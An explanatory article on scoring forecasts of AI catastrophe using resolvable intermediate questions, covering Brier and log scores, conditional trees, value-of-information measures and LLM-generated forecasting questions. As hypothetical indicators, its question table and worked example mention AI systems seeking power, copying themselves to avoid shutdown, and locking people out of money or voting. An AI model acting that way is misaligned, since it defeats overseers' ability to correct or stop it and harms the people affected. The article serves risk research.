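# Judging forecasters of AI catastrophe by intermediate questions that resolve

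## Why a forecast of a one-time catastrophe cannot be scored

People who have studied artificial intelligence (AI) closely disagree, by a factor of more than a hundred, about the chance that it will cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Governments and donors would like to know whose estimate to rely on. On most subjects they could compare each forecaster's past predictions with what happened and listen to the ones who did well. But a catastrophe of this kind can happen at most once, and checking the forecasts after it happened would be too late to help. So some researchers, among them the psychologist Philip Tetlock, have proposed judging forecasters on questions that bear on the risk and will have known answers within a few years. People still disagree about how much good answers to those questions reveal about a forecaster's judgment of the catastrophe itself.

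### Scoring ordinary forecasts

The outcome of a single forecast is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. If a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one, since three in ten such days should be dry. Many forecasts together can be checked for *calibration*, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gave a 70% chance, about 70% happen.

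A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells the town nothing about which days will be wet. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% on half of the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains on nine in ten of the first group and one in ten of the second. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but can tell wet days from dry ones. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measure this ability, which they call refinement, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

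A scoring rule puts both qualities into one number. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better. In the rainy town the forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25, and the rival averages 0.09. (Some authors use a version that doubles all these figures.)

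The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is zero, and all others are negative. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 80% and 30%, and it does not happen. They gave 20% and 70% to the actual outcome, so they score ln 0.2 = −1.61 and ln 0.7 = −0.36.

Both rules are *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster can expect the best score only by stating what he or she believes (reviewed in Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a Brier score of 0.21. Saying 90% to sound confident worsens the expected score to 0.25.

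The Brier score and the log score treat probabilities near zero very differently. Suppose one person gives an event one chance in a thousand, another gives it one in a million, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are almost identical, 0.998 and 0.999998, while their log scores are −6.9 and −13.8. A person who called the event impossible gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. For this reason, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the log score for work on human extinction and similar disasters, where most of the probabilities are tiny.

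Log scores also convert directly into evidence. The difference between two people's log scores is the logarithm of the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability one person gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. In the example above, the ratio is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5 to 1. By Bayes's rule, the outcome should multiply someone's odds on one set of probabilities over the other by this ratio. Ratios from separate questions multiply if the questions are independent, so small advantages grow quickly. If one forecaster says 60% on each of 500 questions, another says 50%, and 300 of the events happen, no single answer favors the first forecaster by more than 1.2 to 1, but the 500 answers together favor the first by more than 20,000 to 1.

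From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran four yearly forecasting tournaments on world politics and economics. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019) describes how thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for more than 500 events and were ranked by their Brier scores. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, who wrote the paper and whose team won, called the top 2% each year *superforecasters*. The superforecasters stayed accurate year after year on a wide range of topics. If luck had put them at the top, their scores should have fallen back toward the average the following year.

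### One event and two forecasts

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, brought together two groups to debate the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100. One group put the probability at 0.12% and the other put it at 20%.

| | No catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the lower forecaster | 99.88% | 0.12% |
| Probability from the higher forecaster | 80% | 20% |
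| Likelihood ratio | about 1.25 to 1 for the lower | about 167 to 1 for the higher |

If the century passes safely, the ratio is 0.9988/0.80. Someone who began with no preference between the two forecasters would be about 56% confident in the lower one in 2100. If the risk is spread evenly from 2023 onward, each year without a catastrophe favors the lower forecaster by only about 1.003 to 1. If the catastrophe does happen, the evidence for the higher forecaster is overwhelming, but there may be nobody left to use it.

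The obstacle is that there is only one case, not the size of the disagreement. If the same two people had given the same two numbers for fourteen independent dangers, and none had come about, the ratio would already exceed 20 to 1 in favor of the forecaster who gave the lower number.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no track record can validate an estimate of this risk, because the event is unlike anything forecast before, it is rare, and the wait is too long. To illustrate the problem of rarity, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always states it, while G never goes below 1% and so overstates every risk smaller than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion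 under the Brier score, before F has a 95% chance of showing the better record. So many are needed because F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly, while luck moves both averages a good deal.

Those totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would affect both scores equally and cancel out, and the same assumptions would require roughly a hundred thousand questions under either rule. That is still about two hundred times the length of IARPA's list, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a track record can't be used to distinguish a forecaster who habitually says 1% from one who habitually says one in a million. Their argument is much weaker for the gap between 0.12% and 20%, because a short run of comparable cases would expose it, and the serious objection there is that such cases are lacking.

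They also concede that skill at predicting AI milestones, such as performance on a test or an effect on the economy, can be measured, and that a good record on some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting the next ones.

### Nearer questions

Researchers had been moving toward such milestones for some years, starting from a complaint about IARPA's tournaments. According to *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), the tournament questions looked between one month and one year ahead. They had to be narrow enough for a judge to settle, which excluded the large questions that policymakers care about. In 2017 Tetlock proposed to IARPA that forecasters instead answer clusters of short-term questions, each easy to settle, which together could "tip the scales of plausibility in high-stakes debates."

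Three years later he and the political analyst Peter Scoblic presented the idea to a wider public in the *Foreign Affairs* article *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). They argued that planners who write scenarios get a view too broad to act on, while forecasters get one too narrow, and that a cluster of forecastable questions could show early which scenario the world was heading into. Page and colleagues tried a simple version at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. To follow "US–China tensions", for instance, they asked a crowd to forecast trade volumes, visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. Each of these is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for the thing one wants to know about.

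Karger and colleagues then applied the approach to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster. Ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, in their account, because rigor and relevance pull apart. Questions that resolve soon are of debatable relevance, and the plainly relevant ones may take decades. Accuracy is also the wrong prize if it comes alone, since nobody should celebrate having foreseen a disaster that people could have averted. They wanted early indicators that correlate strongly with the distant outcome and weakly with each other, so that every answer adds something. (They would also score forecasters on how well they predict one another, which requires no outcome at all.)

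Their own example, with invented numbers, shows how the parts fit together. The *ultimate question*, the far-off one that people care about, is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. (*Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, uses human extinction from AI by 2100.) Two *indicator questions* can be checked sooner, and their answers should change one's probability for the ultimate question. The first is whether an AI system will score above 70% on a certain set of programming problems by 2030. The second is whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045. The programming test is now dated, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

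Write U for the catastrophe and c for a pass on the programming test. A *conditional forecast*, P(U|c), is the probability of U given that c has happened. If AI passes the test, Karger and colleagues put explosive growth at 45%, and the catastrophe at 20% with such growth and 8% without it. That gives

P(U|c) = 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4%.

If AI fails the test, growth is less likely and so is catastrophe, and the same sum comes to 1.4%. They give the test itself even odds, so the overall forecast is

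P(U) = 0.5 × 13.4% + 0.5 × 1.4% = 7.4%.

In 2030 a judge can settle whether AI passed the programming test, which scores only one number in the chain, the 50%. Anyone who accepts the chain would then move from 7.4% to either 13.4% or 1.4%. But those two numbers are themselves forecasts about the catastrophe, and the test result doesn't check them. A forecaster could predict every indicator correctly and still be badly wrong about how much the indicators change the risk of catastrophe.

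### From a good score to a trustworthy forecast

There are two ways to argue from a resolved indicator that someone's view of the catastrophe deserves trust. People often confuse them, but they fail for different reasons.

One inference is that a forecaster who has done well on many questions probably has good judgment in general, some of which should carry over to AI catastrophe. For this inference, the content of the questions matters only so far as they resemble the target. The best support for it is that superforecasters stayed accurate over time, which shows that accuracy is a lasting trait of individuals, though only on questions that closed within about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within twelve months. The record gives no reason to believe the prediction, because skill at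 forecasting elections is no guide to alien landings. Predicting AI's progress is much closer to predicting its dangers than predicting elections is to predicting alien landings, but how close is a matter of judgment.

Few long-range forecasts have been scored, and the results are mixed. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts and educated outsiders made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than the others at forecasting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They had no advantage in forecasting which borders would change (0.097 against 0.092), and errors on those questions grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as on the nuclear questions. The groups were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The answer sheet also allowed only steps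 of ten percentage points, and 65% of all the answers were zero. The study therefore provides some evidence about long-range skill, but it can't show whether anyone can tell 0.12% from 1%. Michael Dickens, in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, cites a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, which concluded that nobody knows whether people who forecast well at short range also do so at long range.

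There is little track record for AI forecasts in particular. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) polled specialists on what the field should study, and they ranked ways of validating forecasts that have only partly resolved among the highest priorities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, still listed the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

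The other inference is about the forecaster's theory of how AI might lead to catastrophe. If the theory implied a particular answer to an indicator question and that answer turned out to be correct, the theory gains credit. A single question can be enough if rival theories gave sharply different probabilities. But the inference can be wrong even when the forecaster's record is perfect, because a person can be "right for the wrong reasons," as Karger and colleagues put it.

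Two forecasters could both give AI an 80% chance of passing the programming test, but for different reasons. A worried forecaster might think that AI is improving fast and that people will lose control of it. A skeptic might think that programs are easy to check automatically and therefore easy for machines to learn, which implies little about anything else. If AI passes, both forecasters get a good score, but the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the result doesn't favor either forecaster's model over the other's.

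If the skeptic had said 30%, compared with the worried forecaster's 80%, the result would favor the worried forecaster by about 2.7 to 1. It would favor an optimist over the skeptic by the same ratio if the optimist also said 80%, expecting AI to improve just as fast but thinking that people will keep control of it without much trouble. The result would support the claim of fast progress, which the worried forecaster and the optimist share, but wouldn't help settle their disagreement about control. To support the worried forecaster's 20%, an indicator would have to come out in a way that the optimist thought unlikely, for a reason related to losing control.

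## Finding intermediate questions with conditional trees

Forecasting websites list hundreds of questions about AI, but their users mostly choose questions that are interesting in themselves, which may not be the ones that bear on extinction. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues asked people who had thought about the risk what would change their minds. They recorded the answers as *conditional trees*, diagrams that arrange indicator questions by date and end each branch with the probability that the ultimate question resolves yes.

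### An hour with each expert

The ultimate question was whether the world's population would fall below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. McCaslin and colleagues asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters in separate interviews of about an hour. They had hoped to include people who thought the risk was high and people who thought it was low, with some in each group expecting fast AI progress and others slow. But they found their experts through their funders and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk above 10%, with only one below 1%. (In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran in 2022, the median expert said 3%.) McCaslin and colleagues added the three superforecasters to bring in lower estimates.

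Each interview began with a short explanation and a request for the interviewee's P(U). The interviewee then thought up events that could happen by a first date, usually 2030, and would raise P(U) a lot. The interviewee had to think each event had at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviewee picked the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. The interviewer drew the result as a tree and repeated the exercise for two later dates, by default 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

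The default dates didn't suit people who expected powerful AI very soon, so interviewers began letting people choose their own. They also later regretted not asking how likely each event was, since an event that would change someone's mind is of little use as an indicator if it almost certainly won't happen. On average, an event would nearly double the interviewee's P(U).

### From a worry to a checkable question

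Few of the events described in the interviews were specific enough for a judge to resolve. One expert worried about a "warning shot" in which AI systems lock many people out of some important part of life, much as a government blacklist does. The written question resolves yes if any of five things happens in some country by 2030. Two of the conditions are that AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year, or that they stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The other three set similar thresholds for travel, internet access, and housing or jobs.

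A team at the institute drafted the questions. For each event, one writer tried several versions and imagined cases in which a version would resolve yes even though the expert's worry had not come true, or no even though it had. The writers also changed thresholds and dropped conditions so that neither answer would be nearly certain, and they tried to keep the questions short. They ended with 75 questions, but 15 of these have no finished criteria in the published list, a few because they were too similar to others.

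Drafting can change what a question is about. The expert who described the lockout added that society's response would be inadequate, but the finished question leaves this out. So a lockout followed by strong new laws would count as a yes, even though that outcome might make the future safer.

### Filtering and rating

Twenty minutes of careful thought on each of 75 questions would have taken each forecaster 25 hours, so McCaslin and colleagues ran a quick first round. Eight superforecasters, all skeptical of the risk, spent about a minute per question estimating the probability of a yes and the probability of extinction given a yes. Five people from the institute's circle who knew the concerned experts' thinking stood in for those experts and ranked the questions.

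Thirteen questions reached the main survey. Eleven came from the interviews, including two the researchers drew at random from the bottom half of the rankings to check the filter. The other two were the most popular long-range AI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The eight superforecasters spent about twenty minutes on each question. The survey also included eleven concerned experts, who had less time and answered three or six questions each, so each question got only four to six expert answers.

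Many of the superforecasters' first answers contradicted each other. Someone who gives the lockout a 20% chance, and extinction a 5% chance if the lockout happens, must put extinction at at least 1% overall, because that path alone contributes 1%. The survey software flagged these contradictions and prompted people to revise their answers.

From the answers, the researchers calculated each question's *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change his or her own probability for the ultimate question. The table gives it as a percent of maximum, where 100% would mean that the answer settles the ultimate question. (*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of mental work.)

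| What a "yes" means | Due | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world responds inadequately | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems lock many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
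| Biologists think extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI beats graduate students in a broad exam (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI buys goods on its own on a large scale | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

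Most of these numbers are small. The experts expected to learn far more from the later questions, which averaged 5.9%, than from those due by 2030, which averaged 0.63% (p = .043). This is a problem for anyone who hopes to compare forecasters soon. The superforecasters expected to learn about the same small amount from both.

The two groups disagreed most about the question of whether there would be no aligned AGI in 2070. For the experts this was the most informative question, and a yes would raise their estimates by about half, while the superforecasters would on average lower theirs slightly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought a world without aligned AGI would most likely have no AGI at all. The criteria allow that reading, because the question resolves yes if no system has the required abilities, whether or not dangerous systems exist.

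The experts who rated the lockout question thought extinction more than twice as likely after a lockout as without one. When the Forecasting Research Institute summarized the study online, a commenter asked why, since a frightening incident might push governments to act. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke much of a response. It added that in its 2023 debate between concerned and skeptical forecasters, the concerned group, which included many of the same people, would have become less worried after incidents that killed many people or did great damage. The experts' answer is hard to interpret because the question lacked the clause about a poor response, so each expert had to guess what the response would be. The missing clause doesn't explain their answer, though, since leaving it out should have made a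 yes less alarming.

### A tree with its numbers

Rating questions one at a time doesn't produce a tree, because the answers may overlap. If two questions track how fast AI is improving, the second adds little information once the first has resolved. So in early 2024 the researchers took four of the superforecasters' top questions, on pathogens, lockouts, mass deaths and power-seeking, and listed all 16 combinations of yes and no. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination, with the 16 adding up to 100%, and the probability of extinction if that combination occurred.

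The published summary keeps two of the four questions and starts from the group's 0.94% overall probability of extinction. The tree forks first on the pathogen question, which resolves yes if by 2030 enough experts on a panel believe that someone could make an extinction-level pathogen within 70 years for under $5 million. Each branch then forks on whether, by 2050, AI systems kill more than a million people without any human intending it and the world does little to prevent a repeat. The forecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both answers would be yes, and in that case they put extinction at 6.21%, or 6.6 times the starting figure. If both answers are no, their estimate is about half the starting figure.

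Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives about 0.18%, less than a fifth of 0.94%. So more than four-fifths of the extinction risk these forecasters see is on branches where at least one of the two alarming events does not happen. Four yes answers on the skeptics' own full tree would multiply their estimate by 10.7, to about 10%, which is still below the 17% that the experts in the main survey started with.

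The starting figure of 0.94% is not stable. The superforecasters had averaged 0.25% in the main survey about seven months earlier. Five of the seven had not changed their forecasts since then, but one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. The second change alone raises the average of seven people by almost half a percentage point.

People who disagree with the tree's probabilities can still use its questions. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends taking another person's questions and filling in one's own probabilities, because correcting a flawed model is easier than building one. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues invited the public to do something similar. They posted the ultimate question on Metaculus with four of the indicators and asked for forecasts of extinction conditional on each indicator.

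### Are these better than popular questions?

A follow-up survey tested whether the interviews had produced better questions than those that already existed. The superforecasters rated another eight popular questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, along with two interview questions that had failed the first filter, which allowed a comparison of 13 interview questions with 10 popular ones. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and raters this could be chance (p = .10). Two of the popular questions, on whether AI will generate a good full-length film and whether a language model will beat a top chess player, scored 0.00 for informativeness.

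The scores of individual questions are much less reliable than the overall comparison. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in either group's main ratings. A single forecaster can also move a question to the top of the ranking. One superforecaster gave the lockout a 0.5% chance and would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of their extinction risk depended on the lockout. This answer scored 25% of the maximum. Without it, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the ninefold advantage would shrink to roughly sixfold.

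The researchers defend counting such answers fully because one dissenter among eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice between median and mean matter a lot. Their first filter ranked questions by the median superforecaster's answer, which one extreme answer can barely change, and it eliminated the question about mass deaths. The final ranking uses the mean and puts that question first, again because of one person's answer.

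People also changed their own ratings from one survey to the next. For the questions due by 2030, the correlation between the one-minute ratings and the twenty-minute ratings two months later was only 0.03. All the superforecasters who gave quick ratings thought the question about deep-learning revenue was worthless, but with more time they ranked it second among those due by 2030. Ratings of the later questions were much steadier. The stand-ins' rankings of the 2030 questions were negatively correlated with the experts' rankings. The experts ranked the AI purchasing question second, though it was in the survey only because of the random draw from the bottom half. The filter may well have rejected questions that the experts would have rated higher than the ones it kept.

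The comparison was also uneven, because most of the interview questions had passed a filter for informativeness, which partly relied on the same superforecasters, while the popular questions had been filtered only for popularity. The two interview questions from the random draw averaged 0.14%, and the ten popular questions averaged 0.12%. Two questions from the bottom half can't establish much, but much of the advantage may have come from filtering rather than interviewing. A fairer test would have applied the same informativeness filter to the 265 popular questions the researchers had collected.

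The case for the interviews is stronger on subject matter. Alignment and harm from AI were each the topic of 20% of the interview questions, compared with 12% and 7% of the popular questions. One of the researchers compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the popular questions and judged that existing questions fully or mostly covered only two.

### Choices in the method

The interviews worked forward, from the nearest date to the furthest. McCaslin and colleagues wonder whether working back from the last date before the catastrophe would give different questions, but they haven't tested this. One drawback of working forward is that the 10% minimum could apply to an event assuming the earlier ones had already happened. Three such events in a row, each at exactly 10%, would have only a 0.1% chance of all happening, so almost nobody would expect to see the last one, even though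 it might be a clear sign of danger.

They also have doubts about the 10% minimum. Experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and some may have aimed for 10% because the interviewer had mentioned it. A skeptic can also find an event much less likely than a worried expert does. On average, the experts gave the lockout a 37% chance, while the superforecasters gave it 16%. A question can only separate forecasters if it has a fair chance of resolving either way, so a higher minimum seems sensible, perhaps applied to a skeptic's probability.

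In most interviews, the interviewer asked about signs of rising risk and switched to signs of falling risk only if the interviewee's estimate was already very high. This makes sense for someone whose estimate is 0.1%, because it can hardly fall any further. But for someone at 50%, good news could be just as informative as bad, and a set of questions mostly about rising risk may leave out the achievements that would reassure worried forecasters.

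Question writers also have to choose between single and combined conditions. Of the 25 alignment questions, ten joined different themes, eight of them with "and". Joining conditions with "and" can make a strong signal out of weak ones, such as high spending on AI together with political neglect of safety, but it also makes a yes less likely and the question harder to think about. Joining them with "or" makes a yes more likely but harder to interpret. One question resolves yes if rich Americans give much less to charity, corruption rises in the US or Europe, or autocracy spreads. Both groups rated it near the bottom, and it's hard to see what a forecaster would have shown by getting it right.

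The main drawback was the amount of labor required. The project took 24 interviews and a team of question writers, and experts were glad to talk for an hour but much less willing to rate questions afterward. McCaslin and colleagues would now ask for fewer events in each interview and write up only one or two. They also suggest giving some of the work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

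### Questions written by language models

In late 2025, language models could not reliably write good forecasting questions unaided. *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) describes a trial in which the forecasting company Good Judgment asked four leading models for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favored questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia has a veto over the Security Council. Gemini relied on exact casualty counts being available. Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without any way to measure them. These faults are real, although the trial used one prompt on one subject and Adler writes forecasting questions for a living.

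A system that discards most of its draft questions does much better. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that started with 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Models that could search the web turned these into 14,073 questions, and other models checked each one for quality, ambiguity and whether anyone could settle it. The system kept only questions with top marks on all three, and 1,499 remained after it removed duplicates. A human expert checked 100 of them and found three that had no valid answer. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate a failure rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% for questions people write for Metaculus.

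These questions were about the last months of 2025, and clear wording doesn't make a question informative about something further off. In an experiment that comes closer to testing this, Bosse and colleagues had a model write three to five subquestions for each of 500 of their questions. Another model researched and forecast the subquestions before a final forecast of the main question. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, though some of that may be due to the extra research, since the subquestions brought in new material gathered two days later. They leave conditional questions, which a tree needs, to future work.

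Two papers from 2026 deal directly with finding informative questions, or *cruxes*. One of them, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, prompts a model to express each crux as two opposing premises about objective facts, not anyone's beliefs. Several of the best-rated interview questions would break that rule because they depend on what a panel of experts thinks.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures how good the cruxes are. Eight models each wrote one crux for each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, to resolve within a given 30 days. Another model determined when each crux had resolved, and the score was the size of the change in the market's probability between the day before and the day after. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits (a bit is the information in the answer to a fifty-fifty question). Picking moments at random would have averaged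 0.007, and picking the biggest move with hindsight would have averaged 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random. Scores correlated strongly with the models' general ability (0.90), so stronger models may well do better.

Small differences in wording had large effects. In one market, traders bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved sharply on the arrests, so Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account. When two cruxes had very similar wording and both set a numerical threshold, they resolved in opposite ways 24% of the time.

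Dai and colleagues acknowledge that market prices can move for reasons unrelated to the crux, but prices at least record how traders changed their minds. A market on extinction by 2100 would be a poor substitute, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that it would happen. The ratings in the conditional-tree study record only how people expected to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to the same people after the 2030 questions resolve to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would.

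## Measuring what an answer would tell

To decide which of two forecasters to trust, one needs to know how strongly an answer would favor one of them, as well as how much it would change each one's mind about catastrophe. An answer can change both forecasters' minds a great deal without giving any reason to prefer either. It can also heavily favor one of them even though both think it has nothing to do with catastrophe.

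### Value of information

Suppose a forecaster gives AI catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if that happens she will raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, use these numbers to illustrate a fairly informative question. There is no need to ask what she would think if the event didn't happen, because her other answers settle it. Her 20% has to be the average of her two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each answer is:

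0.20 = 0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × P(U|not c)

This makes P(U|not c) 15.7%. (Rosenberg and colleagues worked out this fourth number for their participants in the same way and never asked for it.)

The log score gives a way to value a change of mind. Say the event has happened, so she now believes 28%. If she left her old forecast of 20% standing, the log score she could expect, judged by what she now believes, would be

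0.28 × ln 0.20 + 0.72 × ln 0.80 = −0.611.

If she updates to 28%, she can expect

0.28 × ln 0.28 + 0.72 × ln 0.72 = −0.593.

The difference, 0.01835 before rounding, is what she expects to gain by updating. Statisticians call it the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the new probability from the old one. For a new probability p and an old probability q, the formula is

KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

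The formula gives zero when p and q are the same and a larger value the further apart they are. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster's probability falls from 20% to 15.7%, and the formula gives 0.00615.

She can't know in advance which of these gains she will get, so the value of information averages them, using her own probability for each answer:

0.35 × 0.01835 + 0.65 × 0.00615 = 0.0104

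Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms instead of natural ones. That divides every figure by about 2.3, so on their scale the question is worth 0.0045.

No answer could be worth more to her than the answer to the ultimate question. She thinks there is a 20% chance of learning that the catastrophe will happen, which would gain her ln(1/0.20), or 1.609, and an 80% chance of learning that it won't, which would gain her ln(1/0.80), or 0.223. The probability-weighted average of these gains is 0.500. This is the *entropy* of U, a standard measure of how uncertain she is. The question about copying and shutdown is worth 0.0104, or 2.08% of that maximum. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect this percentage, because changing it scales both numbers equally.

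Two percent seems very low for a question that would move her up by 8 percentage points or down by 4. This is partly because, for small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so a shift half as large counts for only a quarter as much. She expects this answer to move her by an average of 5.6 percentage points, and the ultimate answer by 32, so the question scores 17.5% of the maximum when measured in percentage points.

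The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* uses the same quantity under its name in information theory, *mutual information*. It is zero if the two events are independent, and it is symmetric, so learning about the catastrophe would tell her exactly as much about the indicator as the indicator tells her about the catastrophe. (The essay's sample code labels its results as bits but calculates them in base 10. Anyone comparing them with true bits should multiply by 3.3.)

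The essay also suggests asking for all four numbers without requiring them to be consistent. In its example, an expert first gives U a probability of about 10%, then thinks through a related event and gives new answers that imply 13%. The essay treats this conflict as information, since thinking about the event has evidently changed the expert's mind. This method helps draw out what someone believes, but the score then mixes the value of knowing the answer with the effect of thinking about the question.

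### What a skeptic can expect to learn

The averaging rule that gave 15.7% also limits how far anyone can expect to move. P(U) must be at least P(c) × P(U|c), the rule that the conditional-tree survey used to catch contradictory answers. It follows that

P(U|c) ≤ P(U)/P(c).

This limit is tight for skeptics. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise the forecast to 1%. McCaslin and colleagues give the more extreme example of a forecaster at one in a million, who must think the chance of ever reaching 0.1% is at most one in a thousand. So skeptics who expect their forecasts to stay about the same over the next few years may simply be consistent, and their answers don't show that they are stubborn.

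This limit also lowers the maximum value an answer can have. On the base-10 scale, the ultimate answer is worth 0.24 to someone at 25% and 0.0034 to someone at 0.1%, about a seventieth as much. Ranking questions by raw value of information would therefore make nearly all of them look more important to the concerned forecaster. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The logarithm alone doesn't achieve this, because the divergence is still almost nine times as large for the second change as for the first. That is much better than squared differences, which would make it 900 times as large, but the order reverses only when each divergence is divided by its maximum. The first change is then 4.9% of its maximum and the second 0.8%.

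Percent of maximum can make a tiny change in risk look important. A skeptic might put the risk at 0.1% and believe catastrophe is possible only if a certain event happens, which has a 10% chance. If the event happens, the skeptic's forecast rises to 1%, and if it doesn't, the forecast falls to zero. This question achieves 29% of the skeptic's maximum, compared with 2.08% for the forecaster at 20%, but its raw value is less than a quarter of the raw value for that forecaster. The percentage is better for finding what a person's opinion depends on, while the raw value is better for estimating how much the person's log score would improve.

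Both figures use the forecaster's own probability that the event will happen, which could be badly wrong. A skeptic may expect to learn little from a question only because a yes seems so unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore recalculated the value of each question to the skeptics, using the concerned group's probabilities for the events but keeping how much the skeptics said they would change their minds. For a question about whether AI would develop certain dangerous capabilities, the median value to the skeptics rose about 120-fold, and the question moved from eighth to second in their ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues think gaps like this create an opportunity to bet, because one side thinks the other will be more surprised than it expects to be.

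### Value of discrimination

The *value of discrimination* measures how much two particular forecasters can expect the answer to an intermediate question to shrink their disagreement about the ultimate question.

We also measure disagreement with the log score. Alice and Bob's disagreement is the amount she would gain by switching to his forecast if he is right, plus the amount he would gain by switching to hers if she is right. If their probabilities are a and b, this sum is KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), which equals the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

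The value of discrimination is Alice and Bob's present disagreement minus the average of their disagreement if the answer is yes and their disagreement if it is no, weighted by the probability of c. Because Alice and Bob may give c different probabilities, the formula uses a single probability found by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. If the result is positive, they should expect to end up closer together, and if it is negative, further apart. Dividing the result by their present disagreement gives a percentage of the maximum.

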